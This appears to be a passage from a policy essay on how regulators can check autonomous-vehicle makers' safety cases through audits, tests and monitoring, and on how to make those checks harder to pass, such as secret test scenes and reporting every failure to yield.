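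Regulators can reply that companies have the data and expertise, and that audits, confirmatory tests and monitoring will check their claims. This reply has some merit, since no authority could write a safety case for a policy it didn't train. A written case also gives outsiders specific claims to challenge, which a crash rate or a general promise of safety does not.

Each check has limits. An audit can establish that a company reviews its training data, but not that the policy learned the right behavior from it. Confirmatory tests are usually too few to find rare failures. Monitoring finds problems only after the public has been exposed to them, and it depends on honest reporting, which Cruise failed to provide in 2023.

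The Alliance argues that no country currently has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth proposed in the draft GTR. It cites this as a reason against review before deployment in the United States, and prefers document audits and monitoring afterwards. If the Alliance is right, this could equally be a reason for authorities to hire more engineers. An authority that cannot follow the argument for a simulator's realism will have to rely on the company's assurance that the simulator is realistic.

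Authorities could make the checks harder to pass without asking for an explanation of every decision. For the pedestrian claim, they could keep a set of test scenes secret from the company, choose some of the track tests themselves and have an outside team search for cases where the car doesn't yield to a pedestrian. They could also require the company to report every failure to yield along with the number of encounters, so that eight failures in 200,000 encounters would count against its claim even if nobody was hurt.
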